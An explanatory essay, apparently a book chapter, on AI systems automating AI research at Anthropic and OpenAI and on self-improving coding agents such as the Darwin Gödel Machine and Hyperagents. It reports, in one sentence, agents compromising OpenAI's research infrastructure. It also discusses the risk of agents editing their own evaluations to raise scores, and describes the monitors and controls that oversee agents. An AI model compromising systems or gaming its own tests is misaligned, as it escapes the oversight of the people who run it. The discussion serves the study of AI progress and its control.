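Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research in a sample week in July 2026, and about 12 percent of the computing power for research that AI systems carried out. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without using many chips. Still, most of the computing power for research by AI systems goes to other work, so any effect on the overall speed of AI progress should appear there first.

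Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026.

### What the agents do

Anthropic's staff wrote their code by hand until 2023 and then began copying short pieces from chatbots. In 2025, Claude started editing files and running programs. By 2026, an engineer could give an agent several hours of work, and the agent could pass parts of it to other agents. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase before February 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Company leaders have cited 90 percent or more, a figure that also counts scripts and experimental code.

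AI systems do familiar kinds of research work, such as debugging. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude went through the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

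Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably have left the errors unfixed otherwise, so the estimate doesn't mean that it gained four years of research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The 3.1 figure includes time agents spend on hopeless approaches. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research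 Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, and agents were doing much more technical support and monitoring of training runs. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

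AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI are doing the same kinds of work as research staff. An agent that repairs a training job may be helping to build its own successor, but it works with the same files, tests and error messages as an engineer. Neither company describes a system that reads its own design and rewrites it.

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged stayed about constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code in addition to suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents could work alone for longer.

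### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Lines of code say little about who is in charge of a task. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure of this, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far existing AI could automate it. Four of the levels explain the index:

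| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | large chunks of the work, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | the whole task, with no person involved |

Suppose a faulty filter has been removing useful text from a model's training data. At AL3, an engineer who had found the fault would tell Claude how the new filter should work and direct it closely while it wrote and tested the code. At AL4, she might ask only why the model has become worse at long documents. Claude would trace the problem to the filter, write a new one and test it under her supervision. At AL5, Claude would notice the problem unprompted and deploy its fix. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had not reached AL5 in any of the work it measured.

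Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. "Leads" is slightly misleading for AL4, since a person still chooses the task and supervises it.

A scale with a few broad levels can make gradual progress look as abrupt as this rise does. For example, Claude might do nearly everything in a thousand similar tasks but need detailed instructions for one awkward step. All thousand would count as AL3. If the next model could manage that step, they would all become AL4, although Claude's share of the work would hardly have changed. This would still save people a good deal of time, because nobody would have to stay close to the task. So the index may be a poor measure of how suddenly Claude improved, though it may fairly measure how much supervision has changed.

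The ratings may also be too high. Anthropic based them on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models as raters. Those models may overrate Claude's work, and the records may leave out corrections that people made. If the models overrated the work equally in February and August, the rise would still be real, but outsiders can't check this without the records.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* quotes the company as saying it publishes such figures to show how close the world is to a model "fully autonomously building its successor". The index is only indirect evidence of that, because a laboratory could reach AL4 on nearly all its work and still depend on people for a few decisions that affect everything else.

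### Who chooses the work and checks it

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

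"Intern" seems about right for these agents, because they needed a lot of help. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents completed the rest alone, and these made up an even smaller share of all attempts, since some attempts failed. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

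High-level planning made up a very small share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This fits the company's claim that people set the priorities, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines.

Anthropic reports faster progress towards independence. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what a good answer would look like, rose from about 26 percent to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. A task counted as a success if another copy of Claude judged that Claude had clearly finished it without needing corrections. OpenAI used different tasks and definitions, so the figures can't show which company's agents are better.

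Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 points when one of its researchers took a wrong turn during an investigation. It showed Claude the work up to each of those points and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the investigation ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's better 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

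Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researchers made mistakes, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who always took Claude's advice would avoid some mistakes but spoil many good decisions. The improvement over five months still matters, because an investigation consists largely of such choices.

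In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues, working outside the companies, ran a more demanding test. They had agents take on whole research projects and had human researchers assess the results. The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the agents' papers. Being able to execute a plan is evidently still not enough to produce research that an expert accepts.

Checking has also become a large part of the remaining human work. Engineers at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public website.

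AI systems now do much of the work at Anthropic and nearly all of the routine checking. There are too many agents for people to supervise closely. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examines each action before it takes effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month, or over 20,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious.

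People can still stop the work, as OpenAI did in July. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August it imposed further controls on its Astra model. The number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with models of that class fell by 59 percent in the following week, but researchers used more chips for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. A company can therefore halt work on one model without slowing its overall research nearly as much.

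### How AI can write most of the code while progress changes little

Claude's largest measured gain is on a small, well-defined task. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

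Anthropic warns against reading this as a speed-up of real training. The result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and a laboratory's engineers have already spent years improving the code for their largest runs. The comparison between models is more useful because it shows that Claude became much better within a year at one part of research, in which someone else has set the goal and progress is measured with a timer.

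The amount of code also has to be interpreted with care. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Suppose coding makes up a share c of research work, AI affects only the coding, and each project needs a fixed amount of code. The earlier formula for partly automated work then limits the overall speed-up to 1/(1 − c), however much faster the coding gets.

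A laboratory can also use cheap code in place of some other work, for example by running a quick test when it would once have thought harder about an idea. A simple way to allow for this is to let progress depend on code^c × other work^(1−c). The table shows what happens if code grows eightfold and the other work doesn't change:

| Coding as a share of research | Limit with a fixed need for code | Speed-up if code can replace some other work |
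|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times |

These shares are only examples, and in every row AI could be writing nearly all the code. If research depends just as much on chips for experiments, and the number of chips stays the same, a 1.9-fold speed-up shrinks to about 1.4-fold.

Kwa, a METR researcher, used a model of this kind to argue that an eightfold increase in code implies a much smaller speed-up of research. Others at METR disagree with him. A reader of his post pointed out that if engineers had spent half their time on other things, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, their output of code could at most have doubled. So either the proportions can change or much of the extra code adds little, and both are plausible. Anthropic's staff have used Claude to build exploratory tools and clear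 up old problems, and the company now has more new ideas than it can pursue. It may be testing many more ideas without finding good ones much more often.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. This coincided with growing use of agents, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown a lot. More experiments are better evidence of faster research than more code is, though some may be ones that a researcher short of time would sensibly have skipped.

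Researchers' own estimates are much higher than these figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. The numbers came from informal Slack polls, and METR gave them very little weight. People had answered quickly, and a company doesn't become 12 times as fast just because individuals finish their own tasks 12 times as fast.

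In METR's 2025 randomized trial, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data on how much AI speeds up developers. The trial is now better evidence of how badly people judge their own speed than of what current agents can do. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey of its staff for its small sample and the wording of its questions.

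### Whether progress as a whole has become faster

A better measure is how fast new models improve. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with the company's data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

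Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate of the pace is roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are handled, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included.

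One year is a short time in which to recognise a change of pace. The writer Ramez Naam distinguishes a higher level of ability from a rising rate of improvement. Suppose, with invented scores, that models normally gain 10 points a year and then gain 15 in the third year:

| Year | One unusually good model | A lasting faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 45 | 50 |
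| 5 | 55 | 65 |

At the end of year 3, nobody could tell a single jump from a faster pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's blog commentary on METR's findings, accepts that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change. METR could also see three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026 and fit a faster pace better than a single jump. In the system card published with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated 1.7 without the most recent internal results.

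In the table's lasting faster pace, the yearly gain goes up once and then stays at 15, so even that case is not an intelligence explosion. METR's data cover too little time to show whether Anthropic's yearly gain is still growing, though its researchers think AI's contribution grew over the year.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and progress without it would run at about 1.2. AI therefore speeds up research by a factor of 2 divided by 1.2, or roughly 1.7. METR's low and high estimates of the new pace, 1.3 and 3, give factors of about 1.2 and 2.1. The true figures may be slightly higher, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from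 AI before October 2025.

This helps reconcile METR's figure with Anthropic's statements, which sound more modest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 but did not find a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. A laboratory can move twice as fast as it did a year ago even if AI makes it only 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If human and AI contributions simply add up, the crossover point comes at a research speed-up of 2, so Anthropic may be fairly close to it, though the uncertainty is large enough that it could be well short of it or just past it.

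The index could mislead in either direction. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may reflect only the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more kinds of research task.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much, and he defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster. His reason is serious, but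 the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80 percent figure, which matters most for judging whether the loop is getting stronger.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It wasn't confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Thezvi's "naive extrapolation" is that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. This assumes AI will take over the choice of research directions as quickly as it took over coding. METR found that AI still works mainly as an assistant and can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Rachel Steratore of RAND, a policy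 research institute, thinks people should start preparing now.

Because the change is gradual, even people with inside access disagree about how far it has gone. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR had warned in May that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it, so a laboratory that waits for full automation before taking precautions could go through much of the acceleration without them.

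## Programs that improve their own code

AI agents that do research at companies mostly edit a codebase they share with the staff. A few experimental programs come closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI because they edit their own code. How close they come depends on which part of the system changes, who supplies the measure of success, whether each gain makes the next one easier, and where improvement stops.

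### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber described the purest version of a program that improves its own code in his 2003 paper *Gödel Machines*. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. It begins with axioms that describe its hardware, its software and the available information about its surroundings. Its designer also gives it a utility function, which scores how well it is doing.

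Part of the software, the proof searcher, works through pairs that each consist of a proof and a program for rewriting the machine. Schmidhuber's later essay *2006* (2007) explains that the machine changes itself only once the search finds a proof that the rewrite will increase utility. The rewrite may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. The proof must also show that changing now is better than searching longer for a different rewrite. If the axioms are right, the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

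A program that must prove each change helps can improve only until it runs out of proofs, which in practice happens almost immediately. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that might benefit from a tool for running tests. Proving that the tool helps would require deducing how a trained network will react to it, which depends on the network's training and on the task. A tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to deduce this, but researchers can give the agent the tool and count the tasks it solves. Yudkowsky's plan to prove each change safe faces much the same difficulty.

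*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that proving a rewrite increases utility does not prove that the machine can now solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then went through 80 rounds like this:

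1. A search program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents on the more expensive benchmark attempt 200 in total.
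5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working agents it has produced. Under the paper's formula, an agent that scores 50 percent and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 20 percent and has no children gets about 0.05, so weak agents still have a reasonable chance. This helped, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

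The share of tasks the agents solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which has exercises in six programming languages. The improvements were ordinary engineering, of the kind a person might have done. The agents had learned to view files by line and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

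Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The second row is the best evidence on whether each gain makes the next one easier. The final SWE-bench score was 11 points higher when improved agents did the rewriting than when the original agent did it all. About 51 percent of the agents that improved agents produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent made every change. Still, the original agent achieved 19 of the 30 points without any self-improvement, so most of the gain came from an ordinary search for better designs.

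The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while runs without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. The comparison therefore uses equal numbers of rounds but unequal spending. Some of the 11 points could reflect the larger budget, although more money might not have helped the original agent much, since its gains tapered off early.

The model's parameters never changed, and the system could not edit the benchmark, the archive or the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues expect the underlying model to limit how far this kind of improvement can go, and they don't know whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run.

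The researchers also tried the finished code with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code scored 19 percent on SWE-bench, no better than with the older model, and the improved code scored 59.5 percent. The gains on Polyglot were much smaller. The best agent there had been developed using OpenAI's o3-mini, and its code raised the scores of two Claude models by only a little over one point each. Many of its improvements may have made up for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have.

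### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that mostly improves other programs, but one of those programs helps train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses.

A person first writes a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database and shows it to a language model, together with other programs and their scores. The model proposes edits. AlphaEvolve applies them, runs the new program, scores it and stores it for later rounds. AlphaEvolve used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer but better ones.

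AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code, while its predecessor, FunSearch, could change only 10 to 20. It needs thousands of suggestions rather than millions, and it works better with better models, whereas FunSearch got no benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on testing one candidate. A thousand such tests would take 100,000 hours, but easier tests at the start remove many weak candidates.

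Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several gains inside the company:

| Program | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use | up to 32.5% faster |
| The scheduler that assigns jobs to data centers | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing recovered |

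Speeding up Gemini's training feeds back into the system that found the speedup, but so far only weakly. If "23 percent faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the routine took up about 5 percent of training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that. A saving of 1 percent shortens a three-month training run by about a day. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, an efficiency gain of that size adds less than a tenth of a point to the capability index, so the next Gemini would hardly be better at finding further savings. A laboratory could make many such improvements, but each routine gets harder to speed up once someone has optimised it well.

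The staff time saved may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. This speeds up ordinary research, and people decide how to use the time saved.

People also decide how to measure success, which can be easy in mathematics. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting since 1969, and a computer can check the answer exactly. Google DeepMind says most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Novikov and colleagues exclude any problem whose solutions have to be tested with manual experiments.

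AlphaEvolve mostly improves something other than itself, such as a program for correcting DNA sequencing errors. It can also develop better instructions for its own models, but it doesn't rewrite the rest of its search procedure, which people wrote. Pushmeet Kohli, one of its developers, called the technology "self-improving algorithms" in a May 2026 post, a phrase that somewhat overstates how much AlphaEvolve improves itself.

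### Hyperagents

Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine try to improve its search. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how productive its descendants are. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has agents compare evidence from many tasks and family lines before changing their code, whereas earlier systems used one agent's attempt at one task.

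*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the year's strongest test of recursive self-improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had written the step that proposes improvements, and the agents couldn't change it. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent was very simple, and its only instruction was to modify any part of the code. The archive and the testing work much as they did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

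On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the earlier system, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The researchers then tried two other kinds of task. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote the reward for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Each result in the table is the median of five runs of 100 rounds, except for the first row:

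| Version | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent makes every change | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 is less dramatic than it looks, because the original agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and random guessing would be right about half the time if the conference had accepted half the papers. A reviewer program designed by people scored 0.63. The difference between full hyperagents and the version that people had adapted is small enough that it could be due to chance. So the system started with an improvement procedure that barely worked and rewrote it until it was about as good as one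 written by people.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether what the meta agent had learned would carry over to a new task. They took hyperagents developed on the paper and robot tasks, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The grading agent's score rose from 0 to 0.63. The original meta agent made no progress in the same number of rounds. Moving only the experienced meta agent to the new task gave a score of 0.62, while moving only the task agent gave 0.10.

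This is good evidence that the system had become better at improving agents. The meta agents had added a record of which changes raised the score, and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one note, a meta agent wrote that an early version rejected too many papers and that a corrected version accepted 94 percent of them, and suggested a rule between the two.

But the advantage didn't keep growing. In a longer experiment, both groups could keep rewriting their meta agents for 200 rounds. Those that began with experience reached 0.64 and the others 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The experienced meta agents had already reached 0.63 in 50 rounds while frozen. Experience gave them a faster start, but another 150 rounds and the freedom to rewrite themselves added almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that gains get harder at higher scores. The unchanged language model may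 also have limited the gains. They say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

The system could not change its evaluation or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. This was partly for safety, since a program that can edit its own test can raise its score without improving. The researchers also hid the final test tasks from the system.

### One system or many copies

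These programs also make it harder to say what counts as one system. The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles a single AI rewriting itself, but it worked well as a population, in which each new agent could build on any of its predecessors, and did worst when only the latest version survived. Its intelligence also came largely from Claude and o1, which other companies had trained. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* treats calls to the model as an outside resource and counts only the agents' code as changeable. On that view, the system can rewrite all of itself, but if the model is part of the system, the agents' code is only the less important part.

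In AlphaEvolve, many runs of Gemini suggest changes, Google uses some of them, and a later Gemini trains slightly faster. This could also be described as either one model improving its successor or many copies doing ordinary engineering. Similarly, the thousands of Claude agents at Anthropic are one worker or thousands, depending on whether we count sets of parameters or running copies.

How fast the successor improves depends largely on which part of the system changes, not on which way of counting is used. Over two weeks, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours, and any copy of the model could use the better tools immediately. This is fairly close to the quick cycle Yudkowsky expected, but improving the model itself would still take a slow training run.

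What copies of a model are allowed to decide matters more for control than how many copies there are. At present, people choose the tasks, write the evaluations and decide which results go into the next training run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the script that trains their model, and *Hyperagents* proposes letting agents change how they are evaluated. If copies of one model made all of these decisions together, they would act much like Yudkowsky's single system, even if each copy still did research in the ordinary way.
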